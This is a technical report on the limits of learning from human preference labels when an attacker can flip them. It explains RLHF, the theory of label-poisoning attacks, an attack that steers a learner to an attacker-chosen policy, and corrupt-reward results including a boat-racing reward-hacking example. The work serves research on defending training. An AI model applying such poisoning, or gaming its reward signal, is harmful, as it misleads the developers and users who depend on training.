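# Why no learning algorithm can recover the true reward when human preference labels can be changed without limit

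## How machines learn from preference labels, and what an attacker can change

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it when a good result is easier to recognise than to define, as with a helpful reply or a fair summary. They show people two outputs for the same request, record which one each person prefers, and adjust the system to produce more outputs like the ones people chose. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Casper, Davies and colleagues trace the method to revealed preference theory, the branch of economics that infers people's goals from their behaviour. They credit a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues with popularising the current version. In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT established the standard way to apply RLHF to language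 models, and ChatGPT made the method widely known.

RLHF is now only one part of training a language model after it has learned to predict text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it alongside training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. RLHF covers qualities that can't be checked against a correct answer, like tone and tact. For these, the main evidence of what people want is a set of preference labels, each recording which of two outputs a person preferred, so anyone who can alter the labels can alter that evidence.

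### From comparisons to a policy

Learning from preference labels begins with collecting comparisons. In an example from *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), a student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. Answer A suggests a polite apology, a reason and a new date. Answer B tells the student to say they were busy and let the professor deal with it. A person reads both answers and picks one, and that choice is the label.

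Preference labels often come from paid workers recruited by a data company, though some products also show their own users two replies and ask which is better. Some forms let people say how strongly they prefer one answer, but developers commonly reduce this to a plain "A over B" before training. AI models now produce many of these labels in place of people. According to Lambert, nobody outside the leading companies knows the exact mix of human and AI labels.

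Next, the developers fit a reward model. This is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a request and an answer into a single number, the score. Fitting it requires some assumption about how people's choices relate to what they want. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that every answer has a true reward, written r*, which nobody observes but which reflects what people want and generates their uncorrupted labels. If Δ is A's true reward minus B's, then

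P(a person prefers A to B) = σ(Δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The curve σ rises from 0 to 1 and is one half when the two rewards are equal. Zeng and colleagues derive it by assuming that a judge perceives each answer's reward plus some random error and picks the answer with the larger total. If the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), this gives exactly the formula above.

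Suppose an assistant has to choose between answers A and B, and A's true reward is higher by 1. Since σ(1) ≈ 0.73, about 73 of every 100 honest labels will favour A and about 27 will favour B. Those 27 come from ordinary human inconsistency, not tampering. If the gap were only 0.2, the probability that a label favours A would be σ(0.2) ≈ 0.55, which is hard to tell from a coin toss without many labels.

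To train the reward model, the developers run this reasoning backwards and look for the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. This means minimising the average of −log σ(score of the chosen answer − score of the rejected answer). With 73 labels for A and 27 for B, the best-fitting gap is log(73/27), or about 0.99. That is close to the true gap, and more honest labels would tend to bring it closer.

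The last step optimises a policy, meaning a rule, possibly random, for choosing what to do or say in each situation. A language model is itself a policy, because it assigns a probability to every possible reply. Reinforcement learning adjusts those probabilities to raise the average score from the reward model, minus a penalty for drifting from the model that training started with. The penalty is there because the reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, and a policy that chases its scores too hard ends up exploiting its mistakes. In symbols, the policy π maximises

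average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is the request, y the answer, r the learned score and π_ref the starting model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets how much the drift costs. The best policy has a neat form: it multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r(x, y)/β) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1.

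Assume the starting model is equally likely to give either answer. The trained policy then gives A with probability σ(Δ/β), where Δ is the learned gap. If that gap is 1, the probability is 0.73 when β = 1 and more than 0.9999 when β = 0.1. A 73 to 27 split in the labels can therefore become near-certainty in the assistant's behaviour. If the learned gap has the wrong sign, the policy favours B just as strongly.

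Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids training a separate reward model by solving that formula for the reward. Up to a constant, an answer's reward equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained policy to its probability under the starting model. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the policy directly on the preference labels.

Either method can work from labels that already exist or from labels that arrive during training. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the first case offline RLHF, where the learner has only a dataset collected beforehand. In online RLHF, the learner gathers labels as it goes and can use earlier labels to choose the next comparison. Commercial practice often falls between the two. Lambert describes a typical contract in which labels arrive in weekly batches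 over about six weeks, and the developer tries to improve both the model and the instructions along the way. The distinction matters for security because an online learner may be able to ask again about a suspicious pair, which a learner with a fixed dataset cannot do.

### What honest labels can and cannot reveal

Even with perfect data, "recovering the true reward" can at most mean recovering r* up to an added constant. If A has a reward of 1 and B has a reward of 0, people prefer A 73% of the time. They prefer A just as often if the rewards are 101 and 100, because only the difference enters the formula, so no number of labels can distinguish the two cases. Zeng and colleagues note that, in general, no unique reward function fits the labels best unless someone arbitrarily fixes the value of a reference answer. When people only compare answers to the same request, the constant can be different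 for each request.

The missing constant does not affect the best policy, because adding 100 to every score multiplies every answer's weight by the same factor, and the rescaling removes that factor. But the scores no longer measure absolute quality. Lambert points out that the winning answer in a pair need not be correct, and people may be choosing the less bad of two wrong ones.

A learner can therefore aim either to recover reward differences, here the fact that A's reward exceeds B's by 1, or to find a near-optimal policy, one whose expected true reward is within some small amount ε of the best available. The second goal is easier to meet, because a learner that estimates the gap at 0.1, or at 5, has the difference badly wrong but still chooses A.

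Regret measures how far a learner falls short of that second goal. It is the true reward of the best policy minus the true reward of the learner's policy. An assistant that always gives answer B has a regret of 1, and one that gives A nine times in ten has an expected regret of 0.1. The added constant cancels here too.

Online learners also run up regret while they are still learning. Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, study a setting in which the learner puts forward two answers in each round and receives one label. Each answer has a shortfall: the highest true reward r* available in that round, minus the answer's own r*. Over T rounds, regret adds up the shortfalls of both answers:

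Regret(T) = Σ [shortfall(a_t) + shortfall(b_t)],

where the sum runs over rounds t = 1 to T, and a_t and b_t are the two answers the learner puts forward in round t. In the running example, a round that pits A against B costs 1. Pitting B against itself costs 2, and pitting A against itself costs nothing but also teaches nothing, so some regret is the price of finding out. A good guarantee says that total regret grows more slowly than T, which means that the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

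The formula uses r*, not the labels the learner received, so a learner with corrupted labels can do very well by its own estimate while its regret grows every round.

### The attacker

The attacker might be a dishonest labeller or an outsider who intercepts the labels on their way to the learner. The mathematics depends on what the attacker sees before it acts, what it can change, and how much, but not on who it is.

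A strong attacker sees the learner's choice and the genuine label before acting. In Di and colleagues' model, the learner picks two answers, a person gives a genuine label, and the attacker sees both and decides whether to interfere. The learner receives only the resulting label. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) also lets the attacker see the genuine label first. Its learner gets only one label for each behaviour it tries, so it cannot detect a changed label by asking again.

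A weak attacker must choose its corruptions before the learner picks a pair to compare, though it may still know a lot. Di and colleagues describe an earlier model in which the attacker sees how every possible comparison would turn out and corrupts some of them, but doesn't know which of the corrupted comparisons the learner will look at.

Seeing the learner's choices and the genuine labels helps an attacker a lot when it can make only a limited number of changes. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026), which concerns numerical rewards, explains that a strong attacker can leave most rounds alone and interfere only when the learner tries something it rarely tries, because the learner gives that one observation a large weight. Seeing the labels also reduces the number of changes needed. Suppose the attacker wants to make the two answers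 look equally good in the 100 honest labels, of which 73 favour A and 27 favour B. If it can see the labels, it changes 23 of those that favour A. If it has to reverse labels blindly, some of its changes will favour A instead, and it needs about 50 to get an even split on average.

The attacker's basic move is a flip, which replaces a preference label with its opposite. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, distinguish this from data injection, where the attacker adds its own comparisons. An attacker limited to flips can only relabel existing pairs, so it can't write new requests or answers, and the dataset stays the same size.

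A preference label has only two values, so every flip has size 1. As Di and colleagues remark, a limit on the number of flips is therefore the same as a limit on their total size. The two limits would differ for numerical scores, because an attacker could change many scores slightly or a few greatly.

How much the attacker can flip is its budget. Researchers define budgets in three ways, depending on how the labels arrive:

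| Budget | Where it applies | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Per-comparison budget, c | The learner collects m labels on the same pair | The number of flips among those m labels |
| Total budget, C | An online run of T rounds | The number of flips over the whole run |
| Corruption share, η | Any collection of labels | The largest fraction the attacker can flip; in a fixed dataset of N labels with at most K flips, η = K/N |

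The per-comparison budget comes from *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, by Yang, Lyu and colleagues. Unlike this report, they call the number of flips on one comparison the "local attack cost" and write its limit as a capital C.

These budgets can allow the same number of flips but describe very different attackers. With ten pairs of answers and 100 labels on each, a per-comparison budget of c = 5 allows 50 flips in total, but at most five on any one pair. A corruption share of η = 5% also allows 50 flips, but the attacker can use them all on A against B. Flipping 50 of the 73 labels for A leaves 23 for A and 77 for B, so B looks like the clear favourite.

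Whether the learner knows the budget also matters. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* and *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* both give the learner C in advance. Yang, Lyu and colleagues propose a defence that also assumes its limit is known, but not the attacker's strategy. Di and colleagues treat the known and unknown cases separately. A learner that knows the limit can work out how much to distrust a lopsided count, which it could not do from the labels alone.

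Unbounded corruption removes both protections. The attacker can set every label to any value, so c can be as large as m, C as large as T, and η as large as 1, and the learner is given no smaller limit. Yang, Lyu and colleagues state that no algorithm can defend against an attacker with no limit on its flips per comparison.

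## The argument: different true rewards can produce the same labels

Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2025, *IEEE Transactions on Signal Processing*) claim in a single sentence that no algorithm can withstand unlimited flips, because the attacker can then change the feedback however it likes. They don't prove the claim or define a successful defence, and they move on to attackers whose flips have a known limit. In a later defence, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), two of whom also worked on the 2025 paper, likewise assume that the learner knows an upper bound on the number of flips in its dataset.

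The claim has two short proofs that do not come from the paper. In one, the attacker reverses every label, and in the other, it replaces each label with the result of a coin toss.

Both proofs use worst-case regret to measure how well an algorithm defends against the attacker. The regret of a policy π is max J − J(π), where J(π) is the policy's expected true reward and max J is the highest value that any policy achieves. An algorithm's worst-case regret is its largest expected regret over every true reward that people might have and everything the attacker might do. A useful defence keeps worst-case regret small, or at least pushes it towards zero as labels accumulate.

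### Reversing every label

Suppose an assistant has to choose between answers A and B. In the "flipped world", people prefer A and an attacker flips every label. In the "honest world", people prefer B and nobody changes the labels.

| | Flipped world | Honest world |
|---|---|---|
| True reward of A | 1 | 0 |
| True reward of B | 0 | 1 |
| Genuine labels that favour A | 73% | 27% |
| Attacker's action | Flips every label | None |
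| Received labels that favour A | 27% | 27% |
| Regret if the learner chooses A with probability p | 1 − p | p |

In both worlds, the learner receives about 27 labels for A and 73 for B out of every 100. Since its data have the same distribution in both worlds, it chooses A with the same probability p in both. Its regrets in the two worlds add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. Choosing by a coin toss gives a regret of exactly 1/2 in each world, and no other rule has a smaller worst-case regret.

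The same reasoning works for any reward function r and any number of answers. Let the true reward be r in the flipped world and −r in the honest world. If Δ is the gap in r between two answers, a genuine label in the flipped world favours the higher-numbered side of that gap with probability σ(Δ). After the flip, the probability is 1 − σ(Δ). The logistic curve is symmetric, so

1 − σ(Δ) = σ(−Δ),

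and σ(−Δ) is the probability that an honest person whose reward is −r would favour the same answer. This holds for every pair, so the whole dataset has the same distribution in both worlds. It also holds when the learner picks its own comparisons. The first label has the same distribution in both worlds, so the learner's next question does too, and so on to the end of the run.

The learner therefore ends with the same policy π in both worlds, or with the same random mixture of policies. In the flipped world its regret is max J − J(π), where J is computed from r. In the honest world every value changes sign. The policy π is worth −J(π), and the best policy is the one that was worst under r, now worth −min J. The regret there is J(π) − min J. Adding the two regrets gives

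[max J − J(π)] + [J(π) − min J] = max J − min J.

J(π) cancels, so nothing the learner does can change the total. One or both regrets must therefore be at least half the range between the worst policy and the best. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the proof can use 1 − r instead of −r, because adding a constant changes neither the labels nor the regret. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) pairs a reward with its mirror image in the same way for numerical feedback.

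The learner can't recover the true reward, just as it can't find a good policy. Suppose it estimates the gap between A and B as e. The true gap is 1 in the flipped world and −1 in the honest world, so the errors are |e − 1| and |e + 1|, and at least one of them must be 1 or more. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is zero, which treats the answers as equally good and which the learner could choose without seeing any labels.

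In an online run, the learner shows two answers in each round, and its regret for the round is the sum of their shortfalls. An answer a has a shortfall of max r − r(a) in the flipped world and r(a) − min r in the honest world. Over T rounds with the same set of answers, the total regrets in the two worlds therefore add up to 2T(max r − min r). With answers A and B, the total in at least one world must be at least T, out of a possible 2T, so the average regret per round in that world is at least 1, however large T is.

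Even a weak attacker can do this, because it can decide before the run starts to flip every label. It doesn't have to know what people want, see the genuine labels or learn which pair is being compared.

### Why more data, computing power or randomness does not help

More labels normally help because human inconsistency averages out. With 100 labels on A and B, the share that favours A is typically within four or five percentage points of its true probability, and with 10,000 it is typically within half a point. In the flipped world, the extra labels only make the learner's estimate of 27% more exact, and 27% is also the correct figure in the honest world.

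A prior belief about tampering doesn't change this either. By Bayes' rule, a learner multiplies its odds between two explanations by the ratio of the data's probabilities under each. Here that ratio is 1, so a learner that starts out 90% confident that nobody has tampered with the labels is still 90% confident after seeing a million of them. It may do well if its initial confidence was justified, but that justification can't come from the labels.

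A similar problem arises with no attacker at all. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) contains a proof that comparison probabilities cannot separate people's rewards from how closely they attend to them and from their default leanings. In its model, the log-odds of choosing one answer over another equal

attention × reward gap + default.

If a person favours A 73% of the time, the log-odds of favouring A are about 1. Full attention (a multiplier of 1), a reward gap of 1 and no default would produce this result. So would full attention, a reward gap of −1 and a default of 2 in favour of A. Any reward fits if the default can take any value, and the paper concludes that neither a larger reward model nor more labels of the same kind can identify the true reward. An attacker who can write any label can likewise make any true reward produce the same labels.

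More computing power does not help, because every test for tampering takes the data as its input, and the data have the same distribution in both worlds. A detector that flags 95% of datasets from the flipped world also flags 95% of datasets from the honest world, where no labels were changed.

A learner that always follows the majority, or always goes against it, has a regret close to 1 in one of the two worlds. Choosing by coin toss reduces the worst-case regret to 1/2. No other way of randomising can reduce it further, because the proof covers any randomised learner.

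*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) describes the same kind of problem for datasets in which half the points are fake. The real and fake points may form two clusters with the same shape but different averages, and then no method can tell which cluster is real. The paper's solution lets the learner return a short list of answers, at least one of which must be accurate. This is little help to an assistant that has to choose one reply, because the list for A and B would contain both. The solution also requires some fraction α of the data to be genuine, and the list may have to grow as α shrinks, but unbounded corruption allows α to be zero.

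### Replacing every label with a coin toss

The reversal proof fails if −r is not a reward people could actually have. Suppose the learner knows that exactly one of ten answers is good and that the other nine are equally bad. If the attacker flips every label, the good answer will tend to lose to the other nine instead of beating them, and those nine will look tied with one another. Given enough data, a learner that suspected a full reversal could recognise this pattern and flip every label back.

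Flipping every label hides which response people preferred, but a learner that knows about the flipping can reverse it. If the attacker instead replaces each label with a coin toss, the labels contain no information about people's preferences, so the learner can't recover them even if it knows exactly what the attacker is doing.

In this attack, the attacker replaces each genuine label with the result of a fair coin toss. The result matches the genuine label half the time, so on average the attacker changes only half of the labels. Every pair then looks like a tie, whatever the true reward is.

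Under unbounded corruption, the lowest worst-case regret an algorithm can guarantee is therefore the same with labels as without them.

No algorithm can do better against the coin-tossing attacker than is possible without labels. The attacker's labels have the same distribution under every true reward, so a learner with no labels could toss the coins itself, run the same algorithm on the results and end with the same regret.

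The learner need not do worse than it could without labels, because it can ignore them and use the best strategy that doesn't need them. The attacker then has no way to affect it.

The regret is easy to calculate when one of N answers is worth 1 and the others are worth 0. A learner with no labels chooses each answer with some probability, and these probabilities add up to 1, so at least one answer has a probability of 1/N or less. If that answer is the good one, the expected regret is at least 1 − 1/N. A uniform guess has an expected regret of exactly 1 − 1/N whichever answer is good, so no strategy has a lower worst-case regret. This regret is 1/2 for A and B, as before, 0.9 for ten answers and 0.99 for a hundred. In an online run, where the learner shows two answers per round, the total over T rounds is 2T(1 − 1/N).

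Corrupted labels would not necessarily reduce a language model to random text, even though it has vastly more than a hundred possible replies. The model has already learned from ordinary writing and example answers before it is trained on preference labels. Its no-label benchmark is the best its developers can do with that earlier training. The result shows that preference labels add nothing to the guarantee when corruption is unbounded.

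Researchers use versions of this argument to find out how much harm a limited attacker can do. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues, 2020) applies one to numerical rewards. If an attacker shifts every reward to zero for the first C rounds, the learner can only guess during those rounds, even if it knows C.

Di and colleagues adapt the argument to preference labels. They consider d possible worlds with d actions each. In each world, a different action is worth 1/4 and the rest are worth 0. In their model, the good action wins three in four comparisons when the labels are unaltered. The attacker replaces the result with a coin toss whenever the good action takes part, and stops after C such comparisons. It can leave the other comparisons alone because comparing two worthless actions already produces a coin toss.

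Each round uses two actions, so Cd/4 rounds contain Cd/2 appearances, and at most d/2 actions can have appeared C times. For each of the remaining actions, there is a world in which that action is the good one and every label the learner has seen is a coin toss. Di and colleagues conclude that regret must grow at least in proportion to dC. Their theorem covers budgets up to C = T/d, where regret is already proportional to T. An attacker that knows which action is good, and corrupts only the comparisons that include it, can therefore cause regret proportional to T while corrupting only a small share of the labels.

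Coin tosses and full reversal also lie on a single scale. If an attacker flips each label blindly with probability s, the chance that a label favours A becomes

1/2 + (1 − 2s) × (σ(Δ) − 1/2).

With Δ = 1, it falls from 73% to 68% at s = 0.1 and to 59% at s = 0.3. At s = 0.5, each label is equally likely to favor either response, and at s = 1 the attacker has reversed every label.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested the first half of this scale by training reward models on HH-RLHF, a public set of human preferences between chatbot replies, after randomly swapping between 0% and 50% of the labels. For DeBERTa, a model with 86 million parameters, the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers fell by half when 16% of the labels were swapped. For Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion parameters, it fell by half at 33%.

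When 50% of the labels were flipped at random, they no longer contained any information about what people preferred. Training still produced a model that scored every answer, and a developer could easily mistake those scores for a record of human preferences. The scores had a correlation of 0.39 with the answers' length, compared with 0.16 for a model trained on clean labels.

### Producing labels that fit a chosen reward

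An attacker who can write every label can also teach the learner a reward r† of the attacker's choice. The attacker generates each label from the Bradley–Terry model with r† in place of the true reward, so the learner receives the same kind of data it would receive if r† were the true reward.

Suppose that, given clean labels, an algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best with high probability, whatever the true reward is. Given the attacker's labels, it will find a policy within ε of the best *under r†*, which is not the true reward, with the same high probability.

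The reversal result is much worse for good learners, because the regrets in the honest and flipped worlds always add up to max J − min J. If an algorithm's regret is at most ε in the honest world, its regret in the flipped world is at least max J − min J − ε, which is nearly the whole range when ε is small. The figure of one half applies only to a learner that hedges between the two worlds.

Suppose a learner collects 100 labels comparing A and B and follows the majority. If 27% of labels favour A on average, the learner chooses B almost every time, because the chance of a majority for A is less than one in a million. Its regret is then near zero in the honest world and near 1 in the flipped world. A learner that chooses by coin toss limits its regret to 1/2 in both worlds, but it learns nothing from honest labels. Without some assumption about the attacker, a developer has to give up either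 good learning from honest labels or protection against the worst case.

The attacker doesn't need to change every label, even though it could. If it can see the genuine labels, it can move the share that favours A from 73% to 27% by changing only about 46 labels per 100. In general, the smallest average share of labels it must change is the difference between the original and target probabilities that a label favours A.

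*Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (Cheng, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes this kind of disguise, where one problem looks like another with a different best option, as the key strategy in earlier proofs about corrupted comparisons. The paper itself studies a milder kind of error. It assumes that people misjudge the reward gap at first and improve with experience, so that the error in round t is at most proportional to t^(ρ−1), for some ρ between 0 and 1. These errors are too small to disguise the problem completely, so the paper needs a different proof.

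On some problems, every learner's regret still grows at least as fast as the larger of √T and T^ρ. When ρ = 1, the errors never have to shrink, and the regret is proportional to T. When ρ is below 1, the bound allows the average regret per round to fall towards zero.

### An attack on a working algorithm

Yang, Lyu and colleagues show that the same thing happens to an online algorithm, the Preference-to-Reward interface. It lets an ordinary reinforcement learning method, which needs numerical rewards, learn from comparisons. Whenever the method tries a new trajectory (a sequence of situations and actions), the interface checks whether earlier answers already determine its reward. If they don't, it collects m human comparisons between the trajectory and a fixed baseline, and converts the trajectory's share of wins into a reward estimate.

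The attacker wants the learner to adopt a target policy. It produces labels that fit a reward r†, which equals the true reward on trajectories that the target policy could produce and is zero on all others. True rewards are never negative in this model, so the target policy is optimal under r†. Yang, Lyu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the learner finds a policy within ε of optimal under r†.

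They also state that the learned policy is within ε/H of the target in total variation distance, where H is the number of steps in a trajectory. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies assign to the same set of trajectories. This bound does not hold in general. Suppose trajectories have one step, and under r† the target action earns its true reward of 0.2 while every other action earns zero. A policy that takes the target action half the time earns 0.1 under r†, which is 0.1 below optimal. The stated bound would put it within 0.1 of the target, but its distance is 0.5. The bound should be ε/v, where v > 0 is the lowest true reward of any trajectory the target policy can produce. The attack still works when v is positive, because a smaller ε brings the learned policy closer to the target.

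Their theorem on attack cost limits the number of labels the attacker changes before the learner settles on such a policy. With high probability, the number is at most m times the number of trajectories that the reinforcement learning method needs. A corollary gives a bound proportional, up to logarithmic factors, to

d_R² / (ε²α²).

Here d_R is the Eluder dimension, which measures how many trajectories a learner may have to try before it can predict the rewards of the rest, and α is the smallest slope of σ over the possible reward gaps. The bound on the number of changed labels does not depend on how long the system runs. But the theorem gets this bound by counting every label the algorithm could request, so it would hold even if the attacker changed all of them. The attacker needs to change few labels because this algorithm requests few.

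Yang, Lyu and colleagues tested the attack in a simulated 11 × 11 grid. The learner starts in the centre and takes five steps per episode. At each step it chooses one of five actions, whose average rewards are 0.8 for right, 0.7 for up, 0.5 for staying put, 0.3 for left and 0.2 for down. It moves as intended nine times in ten, and otherwise the environment picks one of the five actions at random. A simulated person provides the labels, which compare single actions.

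Without an attack, the learner moved right, the best action, about 98% of the time. Under attack, it learned to move down. Over five runs, the number of trajectories whose labels the attacker had to change grew more slowly than the total number of trajectories, as the cost theorem suggests.

The test shows how much reward an algorithm that learns well from honest labels can lose when its labels are changed. Down is the worst of the five actions, so the learner went from the top of the reward range to the bottom and lost 0.6 per step, or about 3 points in every five-step episode. The grid is a toy problem, and the test does not show how easily anyone could do this to a commercial language model.

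## The same result for numerical rewards and for irrational people

The reversal proof needs two worlds with opposite rewards and identical data, but the data don't have to be preference labels. Researchers had already proved results of the same form, with no attacker involved, for two other kinds of learner. One receives numerical rewards through a faulty channel, and the other watches a person without knowing how rational that person is.

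### Rewards from a faulty channel

Everitt and colleagues wanted a single model for the many ways a learner's reward signal can go wrong. One of their examples is a real boat-racing program that collected points by circling in a lagoon and lost every race. Another is an imaginary household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the highest possible reward.

Their model is the corrupt reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states, the actions available in them, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and a reward for each state. The corrupt version adds a corruption function C, which determines what the learner observes:

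observed reward in state s = C_s(true reward in state s).

All rewards lie between 0 and 1. In the shower, C_s returns 1 whatever the true reward is, and where the sensor works, it returns the true reward. The learner receives only the observed rewards, but we calculate its regret from the true ones.

Theorem 11 of the paper covers the case where any true reward function and any corruption function are possible. It states that for every policy, over any length of time,

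worst-case regret of the policy ≥ ½ × the largest worst-case regret of any policy.

A policy here includes the way the learner responds to the rewards it sees, so the theorem covers every learning method.

The proof takes any true reward R with any corruption function C, and builds a mirror image. The mirror world has true reward 1 − R, and its corruption function subtracts the true reward from 1 before applying C. The two subtractions cancel:

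C_s(1 − (1 − R(s))) = C_s(R(s)).

In each state, the learner therefore observes the same number in both worlds. If C reports every reward accurately, the sensor in the mirror world inverts every reward, which is the numerical version of flipping every label.

The rest of the proof follows the one for labels. The learner behaves the same way in both worlds, so its two regrets add up to the gap between the highest and lowest totals that any policy can earn under R. Applying this to the world where that gap is largest gives the theorem. Although the theorem assumes that every reward and every corruption is possible, the proof uses only that world and its mirror image. Ruling out other worlds therefore does not help a learner unless one of these two is also ruled out.

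The robot is making a mistake by standing in the shower if the shower's reward is false, but if it bakes cakes instead, the cake reward may be false and the shower may really be the best place to be. Everitt and colleagues call their theorem unsurprising, because allowing every corruption function leaves effectively no connection between observed and true reward. They take it as a reason to state exactly how the two are related.

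### When only two states are corrupt

Theorem 16 of Everitt and colleagues shows that limiting the corruption may not be enough, even when the learner's task is otherwise easy. The learner can reach every state and stay in any of them. Some states may be known to be safe from corruption, and at most q of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt. High rewards are also common. For any δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ, so at least half have a reward of 1/2 or more.

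The analysis covers two learners that use Bayes' rule, each with a prior that gives some probability to every world in the class. The simpler learner maximises expected observed reward, so it would stay in the shower. The more careful one maximises expected *true* reward and treats observed rewards only as evidence.

Even so, for any q ≥ 2, some problems that meet all these conditions give both learners a worst-case regret per step that tends to 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of risky states.

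Suppose there are six risky states with observed rewards of 1/6, 2/6 and so on up to 1, and at most two of them are corrupt. After visiting them all, the careful learner decides state 6 is probably the best and stays there. In one possible world, the sensor has swapped the rewards of states 1 and 6. State 6 is then worth 1/6 and state 1 is worth 1, so the learner loses 5/6 at every step. With 100 risky states, it would lose 0.99 per step, although only 2% of them are corrupt.

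The swap leaves the overall list of rewards unchanged, so the learner cannot detect it by knowing how common high rewards are. Going back to state 6 does not help either, because the sensor shows the same number every time. Safe states could help if the learner could find out about state 6 from one of them, but in this model the learner observes only the reward of the state it is in. In the proof, all the safe states have the lowest reward.

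The theorem requires a prior that, in at least one world, makes a single state look strictly better than all the others once the learner has visited them all. According to Everitt and colleagues, almost every prior does this, though some very even ones may not. The result also concerns the worst case. A careful learner with an accurate prior would do well on average, and a fault that swaps exactly the best and worst states might be rare by chance, but an attacker would choose that swap. It can also happen without an attacker, as the boat race and the shower show, because a learner that searches for high observed rewards tends to find the places where the signal is wrong.

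### Inferring what people want from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning is a way of estimating a person's reward function from their behaviour. It usually assumes that people choose the best action, or at least choose better actions more often. The Bradley–Terry model makes the second assumption about comparisons.

People also make systematic mistakes. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. A learner that assumed the student was rational might conclude that the student likes losing sleep over deadlines.

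Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a learner can infer if it doesn't know what kinds of mistakes people make. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which contains all of the person's skill and biases. The planner turns the reward function into a policy, p(R), which is the person's behaviour. So that lack of data isn't an obstacle, the paper assumes that the learner already knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise.

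Even then, any reward function fits. For any policy and any R, there is a planner that ignores R and always returns that policy. There is also an exact opposite of every explanation. Define the negative of a planner by

(−p)(R) = p(−R).

Then (−p)(−R) = p(R). A person who wants R and pursues it with planner p therefore behaves like a person who wants −R and pursues it with the reversed planner −p. In the example of answers A and B, when all the labels are genuine, someone who values A more than B by 1 picks A 73% of the time. So does someone who values B more by 1 but tends to pick the answer they like less.

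The paper illustrates the problem with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, and only a pair of tens in Bob's hand could beat her. She calls. She may want to win the money and think, based on the cards, that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he has the tens. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, but Alice calls in either case.

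Armstrong and Mindermann point out that complete ignorance of a person's reward is equivalent to unlimited corruption of a reward signal, so Theorem 11 applies. For any policy the learner adopts, the person might have a reward under which that policy has at least half the maximum regret. Watching the person in more situations does not solve this, because the unknown planner can account for what they do there too.

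### Whether the simplest explanation is the right one

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simpler one, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this principle does not favour the true reward when simplicity is measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object.

If a planner and a reward fit a person's behaviour, applying the planner to the reward gives a program for that behaviour. The program needs only a short instruction beyond the pair, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. Some absurd pairs are nearly as simple as the behaviour. In one, the person wants nothing and has a planner that always returns their actual behaviour. In another, the person is perfectly rational and wants only to do whatever they do. Both pairs can be written by copying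 out the behaviour and adding a few symbols.

The opposite pair is also about as simple as the original, because it differs only by two minus signs. Suppose a simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of program. A ten-bit difference would then give odds of about 1,000 to 1, but the choice of programming language could determine which explanation is favored. Later observations would not correct a bad choice of language, because both explanations make the same predictions.

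These results depend on using a "reasonable" language, meaning one that can express operations such as negation briefly. A language could have a single symbol for the correct explanation, but its designer would have to know that explanation already. Penalising long running times does not help much either. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the explanation in which the person wants nothing is still among the least penalised, because it takes little longer to run than the behaviour itself.

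The weakest part of the paper is its conjecture that the explanation people would accept is much more complex than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic account has to specify the size of every bias, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate or wine. They add that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple way to separate goals from biases.

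But human behaviour is also complex, and a realistic account of goals and biases could still be the shortest program that produces it. The extra information in that account does not prove that it is longer, because every program that produces the behaviour, including the shortest, contains information about *how* it does so that the behaviour alone does not reveal. The conjecture is therefore open. The argument about opposite pairs does not depend on it, and is enough to show that a learner cannot rely on simplicity to find the sign of the reward.

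A further objection is that the same reasoning would undermine Occam's razor in physics, where scientists also choose between theories that fit the same data. Armstrong's follow-up post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* answers that it doesn't matter in practice which of two physical theories a physicist uses if their predictions are identical. The choice does matter for preferences, because a machine that tries to maximise R will do the opposite of one that tries to maximise −R, even if both predict the person's behaviour perfectly.

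### Replies that add an assumption

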